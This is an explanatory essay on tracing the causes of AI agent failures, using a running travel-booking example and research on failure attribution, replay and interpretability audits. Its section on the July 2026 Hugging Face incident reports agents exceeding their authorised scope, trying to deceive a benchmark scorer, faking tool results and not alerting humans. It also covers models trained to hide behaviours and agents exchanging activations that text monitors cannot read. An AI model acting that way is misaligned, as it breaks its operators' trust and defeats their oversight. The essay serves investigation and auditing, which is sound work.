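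| Method | Correct source ranked first | Model passes per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42%, 38%, 37% | 64 forward | 10 to 16 |
| Leave-one-out | 45%, 32%, 34% | About 41 forward | 10 to 13 |
| Gradients and question | 38%, 57%, 54% | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 to 3 |

The gradient method was always faster, but with one of the small models it was less accurate than either alternative. A system that combined all three small models and used a language model to settle disagreements found the correct source 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best frontier model that Liu and colleagues tested.

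These figures don't measure influence on GPT-4.1. The "correct source" is the step that an automated annotator, with human checks, identified as the basis for the action, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from the model's internal causes. For the $460 fare, the method could quickly find the entry that a careful reader would cite, but the company would still have to remove that entry and replay the booking to test whether it influenced the agent.

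*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler approach, in which a language model reads the whole trace once and names the root cause. This costs a sixteenth as much as examining each item separately. But the method relies mainly on the sources that the agent mentions in its chain of thought, so it is less reliable when the chain of thought doesn't accurately reflect what influenced the agent.

### From a bad entry to its origin

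Once the company has shown that the $500 limit influenced the purchase, it still has to explain why the agent had an old limit. Some kinds of memory are more prone to returning outdated facts than others. On Mishra and Mishra's tasks with changed facts, retrieval by similarity succeeded 30 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the domain. A store that overwrites old facts succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time. Combining the two was worse than using the store alone, because retrieval brought the old values back. When the researchers added outdated records to the customer-support tasks, the combined memory's success rate fell by up to 25 percentage points.

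Overwriting helps the agent but can destroy the evidence. If a new limit replaces the $500 in the database after the booking, an investigator who looks there will find nothing wrong. The company therefore needs to keep old versions where the agent can't retrieve them.

Correcting the original entry may not be enough either. *PACMI* (2026) tests memories that depend on one another. For example, "the client reimburses up to $500" could lead to "budget: $500", which the agent could then use to produce "no need to ask about fares under $500". If the client changes its policy, all three entries are out of date, but a search for contradictions might find only the first. PACMI marks the dependent entries as invalid too, which requires the memory to record how each entry arose. Its benchmark has 100 cases, each with a single three-entry chain, so it tests only a simple version of the problem.

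Deng and colleagues work in the opposite direction, tracing each failure back to the operation that caused it. Their software records every memory operation in a graph that links each message to the entries and summaries that came from it. A language model starts from the messages most relevant to the correct answer and follows these links forward until it finds the first faulty operation that would explain the failure. For the $460 fare, it might start from the old trip's messages and find that the agent had saved the limit without the trip's date.

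The method is slow and often wrong. On 160 real failures, GPT-5.4 identified the exact operation in 38 per cent of cases when it followed the graph, 46 per cent when it searched the operations by keyword, and 19 per cent when it read the log as one long text. Following the graph took an average of 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per failure, while searching took 0.3 million tokens and one minute. The graph had a small advantage on Mem0, where more of the faults arose as the system extracted or updated memories. All the failures were wrong answers to questions, so accuracy could differ for actions such as purchases.

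Even so, the diagnoses helped with repairs. Deng and colleagues rewrote Mem0's prompts for the operations that they had traced errors to with their method, and its score on a set of questions about long conversations rose from 59.1 to 66.7 per cent. Rewriting the prompts without a diagnosis lowered the score to 44.7 per cent. The travel company could delete the $500 note in a few seconds, but if its agents save every limit without a date, other travellers' notes will have the same fault.

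## Explaining failures among several agents

Correcting the $500 note wouldn't explain why the planning agent left the $300 limit out of its handoff, or why the booking agent then paid $460 without asking about a limit. If someone reviewed the two agents separately, both might pass, because the planning agent delegated the task and the booking agent completed the task it received.

### What interaction adds

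A handoff is usually much shorter than the context behind it, so the sender has to leave things out, often without information about what the receiver will need. The receiver gets only a request that looks complete. If the handoff contains a false statement, the receiver may treat it as settled and pass it on, along with new work that depends on it. Responsibility is also harder to assign, for example when the planning agent relies on the booking agent to check prices, while the booking agent treats the lack of a price limit as permission to buy.

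Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued such problems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read more than 150 traces and derived MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. Annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had first refined the definitions together, so annotators who hadn't done so would probably agree less. A labeller based on OpenAI's o1 reached 0.77 against the human labels.

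These labels describe kinds of failure. At least three could fairly apply to the $460 booking: withholding information, failing to ask for clarification and failing to verify the result. Even with all three labels, the company still wouldn't know where the run went wrong.

### Message and delegation graphs

To follow information between agents, an investigator can turn the traces into a graph. Each run of an agent is a node, and so is each message, stored note or shared file. The construction has four steps:

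1. Give every run an identifier that doesn't depend on the name the agent uses for itself.
2. Draw an arrow from each run to every message it wrote.
3. Draw an arrow from each message to every run whose context included it.
4. Mark the messages that assign work, and link each one to the work that followed.

The full graph shows where information could have travelled. The assignments alone form a delegation graph, which shows which agent gave work to which. To explain the $460 fare, the company would search for the limit along the path from the request to the payment. It would find $300 in the planning agent's context but not in the handoff or the booking agent's context, so the limit disappeared when the planning agent wrote its message. Paraphrases make this search harder because a phrase like "keep it cheap" preserves part of the limit without the number.

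As with a retrieved note, an arrow into a context doesn't show that the message affected the agent. The graph also has the same gaps as the traces, so two agents that communicate through an unlogged channel will look independent.

### Finding the decisive error

Failure attribution goes further and asks which agent caused the failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, made this a task that researchers can score. Let F(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i,t) be the run that results when someone replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one and lets the agents continue. The candidate errors are

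C(τ) = {(i,t) : F(τ) = 1 and F(τ(i,t)) = 0}

and the decisive error is the candidate with the smallest t, the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success.

Several steps often qualify. Suppose the planning agent writes the handoff at step 3, and the booking agent decides not to ask about a limit at step 6 and pays at step 9. Correcting any of these steps would prevent the $460 purchase, and the definition selects the earliest, step 3. This is sensible because later errors may only be consequences of the first. But the company might prefer to repair step 9, since a price check before payment would also catch overspending when the limit is lost in other ways.

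Some failed runs have no decisive error. If the agents also booked a hotel above its own limit, correcting either booking would leave the other wrong, so neither of these obvious mistakes would be decisive. The definition also doesn't specify how often a correction must work when outcomes vary by chance. For example, a corrected handoff might lead to an acceptable booking in 70 of 100 replays.

The result also depends on the choice of correction. Adding "maximum $300" to the handoff tests whether omitting the price limit mattered, but adding "buy the $280 flight at noon" would make the run succeed even if the booking agent's real fault was a poor search.

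Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some of which were generated by an algorithm and others built by hand. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, marked the cases they were unsure about and settled disagreements by discussion. The labels are therefore the experts' agreed judgement about what correcting a step would have done. A tool that picks a different step may be wrong, or it may have found another candidate for the decisive step.

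In the benchmark, a model that read the whole log at once was better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure, while one that judged each step in turn was better at identifying the step responsible. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and only 14.2 per cent for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing. The models tested are now old, and RecordRoute scored far higher in 2026, though on different benchmarks.

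| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log | The judge can see how early and late steps relate | It can miss one sentence in a long log |
| Judge each step in turn | Small errors get more attention | A harmless early oddity can look decisive |
| Replay with a correction | It tests whether the correction changes the outcome | It needs a restorable run, and several corrections may work |

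*DoVer* (2025), a debugging system for multi-agent runs, combines reading with replay. A model proposes a cause, edits a message or plan to correct it, and reruns the agents from that point. On tasks from two benchmarks for general assistants, this turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed runs into successes. It confirmed or refuted only 30 to 60 per cent of the proposed causes, because a failed rerun doesn't test the cause if the agents didn't carry out the correction properly. Even so, replay is the best of the three methods when the company can afford the reruns.

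### The Hugging Face investigation

These methods assume a run with a handful of agents. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

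The most detailed public account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had two main records:

- A copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.
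- About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, they drew a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later traced six. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected by a simpler search for any use of the board. Some of these were already in the earlier set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author.

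Other investigations could copy this test. A search for known signs of wrongdoing will miss agents that contributed in some other way, and the resulting graph can look complete because nothing in it shows that nodes are missing. Sampling messages and checking whether their authors appear in the graph gives an estimate of how much is missing.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which are needed to find the earliest error. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent saw the clock. When they hid known times and predicted them, the estimates were off by a median of about 12 seconds and by about nine hours at worst.

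Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search them for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. They used about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided. To build something like a message graph, Sol also picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and rated how much each message changed what its reader did. These ratings are Sol's judgements rather than experimental results.

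### Who directed the agents

An agent with an impossible task founded the board. About ten hours later, it handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took them on often delegated parts to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

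METR found that the successor was not a primary coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, although it would look like the leader in a delegation graph. The search for a way in seems to have begun with a post by the board's founder. Other agents acted on the post, and several different agents coordinated the attack once it was under way. Many joined after reading an announcement, without anyone assigning them a task. A delegation graph would miss these agents, but a message graph would connect them to the announcement.

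It was also hard to tell who had written a message on the board, because any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. The investigators could match a message to the transcript that produced it, so they could usually identify its author more reliably than the agents could.

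Responsibility on the board was often unclear, although the agents had rules for it. They named owners for shared resources and used words such as "hold" and "veto". When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and took their silence as permission.

In one case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. The second agent had earlier found the credentials that gave the group access to Hugging Face, so its veto looks like good judgement only in isolation.

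### Why the agents joined

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

The main evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Models read their transcripts and tagged every reason that appeared in their reasoning:

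| Reason | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents have nearly four tags each on average, so the table can't show which reason mattered most. When a model had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't check the tags in detail. The tags also describe what the agents wrote, which may not be what motivated them. METR's conclusion is the best reading of this evidence, but the size of the gap between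 the two motives is uncertain.

There is more direct evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended, because many of them said so in writing. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

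### Looking for a decisive error in the incident

If the founder had never posted, another board might well have grown in place of the founder's. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before the founder's first message, and OpenAI has said that its agents had used such boards in training since May. The first message may therefore not be the decisive error, even though it looks like a natural candidate.

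The false belief that the scorer checked transcripts is a better candidate. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check them, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. The founder passed the belief to its successor in a handoff, and the successor organised hundreds of agents around it. But many agents had read the benchmark's paper and could have reached the same conclusion independently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out that the benchmark's public code does check transcripts, which makes the belief a reasonable inference.

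The group did catch some errors. When one agent predicted the next wave of container restarts from very little data, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. They could compare it with what happened, whereas an agent normally learned nothing about the scorer until its run ended.

Conditions outside the agents also contributed to the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents shared a software repository, and some had enough budget to run for days. Changing any of these conditions might have prevented the attack, but nobody has tested which change would have been enough. A search for one responsible agent would miss these conditions.

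### What the investigators couldn't establish

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated afterwards. The investigators couldn't query the model, so they couldn't restore an agent's context, remove a message and see whether the agent would still join. Their account of what influenced the agents is therefore based almost entirely on reading records of the attack.

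GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis, was another source of problems. It also powered the other 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

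At least 96 transcripts contain false tool results that the agents themselves had produced, so the harness log, usually the most reliable record of what a tool did, was sometimes wrong. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, but the first search for deception missed them, and the later search missed at least one known case. OpenAI also copied the board after agents had gained administrator permissions on a system that hosted it. METR thinks significant changes to the board are unlikely but can't rule them out.

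METR also doesn't know why so many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Miehling and colleagues claim that abilities can emerge from interaction, and METR's assessment is more direct evidence for this than their parallels from psychology. But the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

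### The published reports

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a web version of the METR report, not a separate investigation. It has interactive charts and a tree of the assignments that reached the 30 sampled agents. A shorter post by Greenblatt (2026) summarises it.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report runs from the events before the attack to the days after it, while the 91-page report by METR and Redwood concentrates on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI also examines why its safeguards failed, a question METR had agreed to leave out, and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. METR's report explains more about how the agents influenced one another, but readers have to rely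 mostly on OpenAI to learn what the company missed.

Both accounts attribute most of the activity to the internal research model. Their agreement is weak corroboration because OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's findings in its own analysis. OpenAI also set the dates and could remove non-public information. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Several LessWrong commenters still objected to the narrow scope, and one argued that nobody should call the report independent when future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That is a fair criticism of the terms, but METR did use its access to expose gaps in the first set of transcripts, and OpenAI responded by supplying more.

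### Measuring coordination

Most of METR's measures of group behaviour are counts, such as the share of messages about each project. Counts show what a group is doing but not whether its members are influencing one another. Information theory offers a more direct measure. The mutual information between two variables is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if knowing X reveals nothing about Y. If X is one agent's past actions and Y is another agent's next action, a positive value means that X helps predict Y.

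Some failures can be explained only by examining both agents together. Suppose a planning agent and a booking agent each independently interpret a price limit as per person or for the whole group, with equal probability. The booking goes wrong exactly when their interpretations differ. Either agent's interpretation alone provides zero bits of information about the failure, but the two together provide one bit. Reading only one agent's transcripts, however many, would never reveal the cause. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information available only from the combination.

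In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk to one another and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Giving each one a persona produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses complemented one another better. Agents can therefore coordinate without exchanging messages, so a message graph with no arrows doesn't prove that they acted independently.

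A statistical measure could also indicate influence where there is none, because two copies of the same model with the same task may act alike without affecting each other. On the Hugging Face board, one agent created a personal mailbox, and about five hours later another did the same. METR believes that the second agent came up with the idea independently, and it found the first clear case of copying only later. Comparing the real group with agents from separate runs that never met would help to distinguish influence from parallel invention.

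### Messages without text

The agents on the board wrote in words, although their messages were often so compressed that the investigators needed the surrounding transcript to interpret them. Agents can also exchange activations instead of text. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li pause one model partway through its computation, combine its activations with another model's, and let the paused model continue. They report improvements of up to 27 per cent over exchanging text, with less than a quarter of the compute, so developers have a practical reason to adopt this method.

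If the travel company's agents worked this way, the harness could still log who sent what to whom, so the graph would have all its arrows. But nobody could search the messages for a $300 limit. A probe or a natural-language autoencoder might recover part of the content if it had been trained on the sender's activations. It would also have to capture how the receiver uses those activations, which could differ from how the sender uses them.

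The company could run a test that doesn't require reading the message. It would record the activations that the planning agent sends when the limit is $300 and when it is $500, swap them, and count how often the booking agent buys the $460 fare. A change in that rate would show that the message influences the purchase, but not that the influence came from a price limit, because the two sets of activations could differ in other ways.

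## Finding a cause that crosses layers

The travel company now has two partial explanations for the $460 fare. The $300 limit disappeared in the planning agent's handoff, and the old $500 note was in the booking agent's context. Each explanation suggests a different repair, but the company can't yet tell how much each fault contributed.

Finding a cause that crosses layers is a fundamental problem, according to Zhu and colleagues, because explanations from different layers have no common unit, errors can surface late, and a busy service mixes many runs. They call for new frameworks to translate between kinds of explanation. An investigator may not need a translation, though, because they can change something in each layer and measure the effect of every change in the same way.

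### Failure rates as a common unit

For any set S of items that an investigator corrects, the reduction in failures is

r(S) = P(failure | recorded state) − P(failure | recorded state with S corrected)

An investigator can change one item, replay the run and count the failures. The item could be a note, a handoff or a tool result. An investigator with the model's weights could also patch an activation. Because the investigator counts failures at the end of the run, a delay between an error and its effect doesn't matter. To check for interference from other customers' runs, the investigator can replay the booking once with the shared data as it was and once in isolation.

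This works only for things the replay tool can change. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of financial agents, points out that three earlier methods change agents' steps but not faults in the infrastructure around them. *DoVer* edits only the messages of the agent that directs the others, so it could correct the handoff but not delete the $500 note.

The investigator also has to allow for repairs that succeed by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.9 per cent of them. *VERSE* (2026), which replays coding agents, therefore counts a repair only if it works a second time.

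### Diagnosing the $460 fare

Suppose the company's records rule out some possible causes. The search tool returned a $280 fare, so a suitable flight was available. The planning agent's context contained the $300 limit, and the harness cut nothing from either agent's context. The old note reached only the booking agent. The harness then paid without checking the price.

The company restores the state just before the booking agent received the handoff and replays it 20 times under each of four conditions. A failure is a purchase above $300, and the numbers are invented:

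| Correction | Failures (of 20) | Failure rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.90 | – |
| Old note removed | 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Limit restored in the handoff | 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The two separate reductions add up to 1.35, which is more than the joint reduction of 0.85 and more than the original failure rate. They overlap because either correction alone would prevent many of the failures. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step then prevents every failure, so each step looks fully responsible.

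The Shapley value divides the joint reduction without counting the overlap twice. According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the unique fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. For a set N of n candidate causes, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [r(S ∪ {i}) − r(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other causes, including the empty set. This is the average extra reduction from correcting i, over every order in which someone could make the corrections. With two causes, there are only two orders:

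φ(memory) = ½ [0.60 + (0.85 − 0.75)] = 0.35

φ(handoff) = ½ [0.75 + (0.85 − 0.60)] = 0.50

The shares add up to 0.85, as they should. But with 20 runs per condition, both are quite uncertain, with approximate 95 per cent intervals of 0.20 to 0.50 for memory and 0.35 to 0.65 for the handoff. The difference between the shares is 0.15, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.40, so the company can't conclude that the handoff mattered more. It would need about 120 runs per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The overlap of 0.50 is better established, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.80.

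The company should therefore fix both faults. It should also add a price check before payment, because one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate between about 1 and 24 per cent.

These replays start too late to show why the planning agent omitted the limit. To find out, the company would restart the run from a point before the agent wrote the handoff and count how often the new handoffs omit the limit. If 2 of 20 do, the original omission was probably chance, but if 19 do, the agent's prompt or model needs attention.

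The replays also don't explain why the booking agent's model accepted an old limit. It may have treated the note as current, or it may have noticed the note's age and ignored it. The company could add a date to the note and replay the booking, which requires no access to the model's internals. With an open-weight model, the company could also compare activations at the note between runs that ended in a purchase above $300 and runs that didn't. A natural-language autoencoder might describe those activations as "the current budget". Patching them would then test whether that representation affects the purchase. The three failures with the limit restored are the most useful runs to examine, because both limits were in the context and the agent still overspent.

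### Whether Shapley values suit agents

Zhu and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't suit agents. The calculation requires a result for every combination of components, but an agent's components depend on one another, so most combinations are either undefined or certain to fail. Without perception, for example, the planner has nothing to plan from. They add that the components' contributions multiply rather than add, so no component has an independent effect to measure.

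The first objection is right about deleting components. Without a booking agent, nobody buys a ticket, so the resulting failure rate can't explain why this agent overspent. But the calculation above compares a faulty handoff with a corrected one and keeps every agent in place, so all four combinations can run. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that older reinforcement learning methods already offered this choice between removing an agent's contribution and holding it at a fixed value.

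The second objection is weaker. The formula accepts any value of r for each combination, including values produced by components whose effects multiply. Shah tested this on a synthetic system that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned those steps estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about zero. The shares summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. This shows the method can handle an interaction when the answer is known, but Shah's validation didn't include real agents.

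Zhu and colleagues still have a point about interpreting the shares, because the pair 0.35 and 0.50 could also come from two faults that don't overlap. In that case, correcting only the handoff would leave a failure rate of 0.40 instead of 0.15. A company that publishes Shapley shares should also publish the four failure rates.

### Cost, replacements and the order of events

Each additional candidate cause doubles the number of combinations to test. At 20 runs per condition, two causes need four conditions and 80 runs, while ten causes need 1,024 conditions and 20,480 runs. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling orders at random within a fixed budget, which makes the shares less precise. Using the trace to shortlist causes also limits the number of combinations.

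The shares also depend on what replaces the faulty item. Shah has the agent take the step again instead of supplying a correct version. Suppose the planning agent omits the limit 95 per cent of the time. Having it write the handoff again would lower the failure rate only from 0.90 to about 0.86, whereas inserting the limit would lower it to 0.15. The first result shows that trying again would barely help, and the second shows that the handoff is worth repairing.

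Adding a candidate changes the shares too. If the company includes the missing price check and assumes it would block every purchase above $300, the shares become 0.39 for the check, 0.29 for the handoff and 0.22 for memory. The shares change even though the original run hasn't, because they describe the effects of a chosen set of repairs. They don't establish who was to blame.

When an investigator reruns an early step, every later step also runs again, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to prevent the failure. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is still clearly above zero, whereas the decisive error is the earliest step that qualifies. With more runs, Shah's method might detect a small effect at a later step and select that one instead. One correction can also change the effect of another. If the handoff includes the limit, the booking agent may never search its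 memory, and removing the note then has no effect.

Human experts don't always agree on the cause either. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, out of a maximum of 1. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that some of this disagreement is reasonable, because annotators make different assumptions about what the agents should have done.

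### Which checks each party can make

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, organise investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access includes the weights and training data, grey-box access includes the logs and other records of a deployed system, and black-box access includes only inputs and outputs. For the $460 booking, the division would look roughly like this:

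| Party | Can examine | Can test | Needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the agent's replies and the confirmation | Whether the purchase broke the request | The company's records |
| Deployer without weights | Contexts, memory, handoffs and tool calls | Corrections to any of these, by replay | Activations and, often, the full reasoning |
| Developer | Weights, activations, raw reasoning and training data | Patching, steering and resampled reasoning | The exact context and the state of the tools |
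| Outside auditor | Whatever the others disclose | Whether the records are complete, and whether replays give the reported results | Access to almost everything |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their scheme with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports high confidence. The company that deployed the assistant has medium confidence, based on its logs and replays. The regulator has only low confidence, partly because the developer has updated the model since the incident.

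More access to the model doesn't always mean stronger evidence, though. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that internal methods give approximate indications, not proof. For the $460 fare, the travel company's replays are better evidence about the handoff than anything the developer could learn from the weights alone.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose collecting the most perishable evidence first. Activations may last only a single request, and the full context is usually lost unless somebody logs it. Weights and training data last much longer, but the developer holds them. The company that first notices the harm may therefore have no access to the durable evidence, and the rest may already be gone. An auditor also needs a verifiable link between the incident and the exact model version, configuration and stored data behind it, which they call model version attestation. Without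 it, the auditor may test a different system from the one that failed. They haven't yet evaluated their procedure on real investigations.

For the travel company, a sensible order, from cheapest to most expensive, would be:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the contexts, memory store, tool results and model version before anything changes.
2. **Search the records.** Look for both price limits in every context and handoff. A user can start by comparing the confirmation with the request.
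3. **Shortlist causes.** Have a language model read the trace and suggest steps to test.
4. **Replay without changes.** If the failure is rare, it may have been an unlucky draw.
5. **Correct the candidates.** Test each one separately, then test them together.
6. **Look inside the model.** Ask the developer to examine only the steps that the replays leave unexplained.

An auditor could repeat a sample of steps 2 to 5 instead of the whole investigation, and a developer would add step 6. If the first five steps identify a missing limit and an old note, the company can fix both without waiting for step 6.

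### Whether more tools find more causes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can expose a failure without identifying its mechanism. That is a good reason to want internal tools, but it doesn't show that investigators find more causes with them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested this with 56 models that they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. There were 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right:

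| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied text-completion prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts that have the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use activations. A second language model wrote many different prompts for them and collected the answers. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave only 34.5 to 35.0 per cent.

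Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. In models that had learned it from documents describing it and had received the simpler training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with an internal tool. With the more robust training against confession, internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

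Some tools helped a lot with individual models. One model's behaviour was scepticism of AI regulation, and the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two prompting tools. Tools made results worse when they distracted the investigator. For example, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

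Sheshadri and colleagues added one tool at a time, so their experiment doesn't show how well several would work together. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly weak investigator by current standards, and a better one might ignore more noise. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly mixed results for clinical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but steering lowered their score for age bias by 0.21.

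An internal tool can help only if it reveals something that the model's answers and explanations don't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, express this as a limit on the gain in accuracy:

gain ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's answer to a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is a set of earlier questions and answers, and V is the model's own explanation. The term I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what X, D and V already provide.

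Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool that reads the model's internals. When they were absent or false, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The researchers suggest that gradients reflected which inputs affected the decision, while the other methods mostly reflected what the inputs were.

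That would also help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from three activation-reading tools on naturally occurring behaviour. Across the numbers of tool calls and token positions they tried for Gemma 3 27B, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. They point out that a planted behaviour can appear in the activations as something absent from the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. A natural behaviour often depends on something already in the prompt. In the $460 booking, a tool that reported "$500 budget" would only repeat what the context log shows.

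Karvonen and colleagues also question how often internal tools suggest a cause that nobody would have thought of. They described four behaviours that natural-language autoencoders had helped to explain, including Claude's misreported arithmetic result, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced what they included.

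Better records and replay seem to help more consistently. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) turned raw logs into graphs that a language model could navigate. With the same underlying model, accuracy at finding the faulty step rose from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent on the algorithm-generated part of the Who&When benchmark. *ReplayRCA* reports that full traces and rerunnable environments also improved attribution in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. *VERSE* found that reading a trace identified the kind of failure far more reliably than the faulty step, and concluded that finding the step requires running the agent again.

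No investigator in these experiments had logs, replay and activations for the same failed run, so nobody has yet measured how much the last of the company's six steps would add to the first five.
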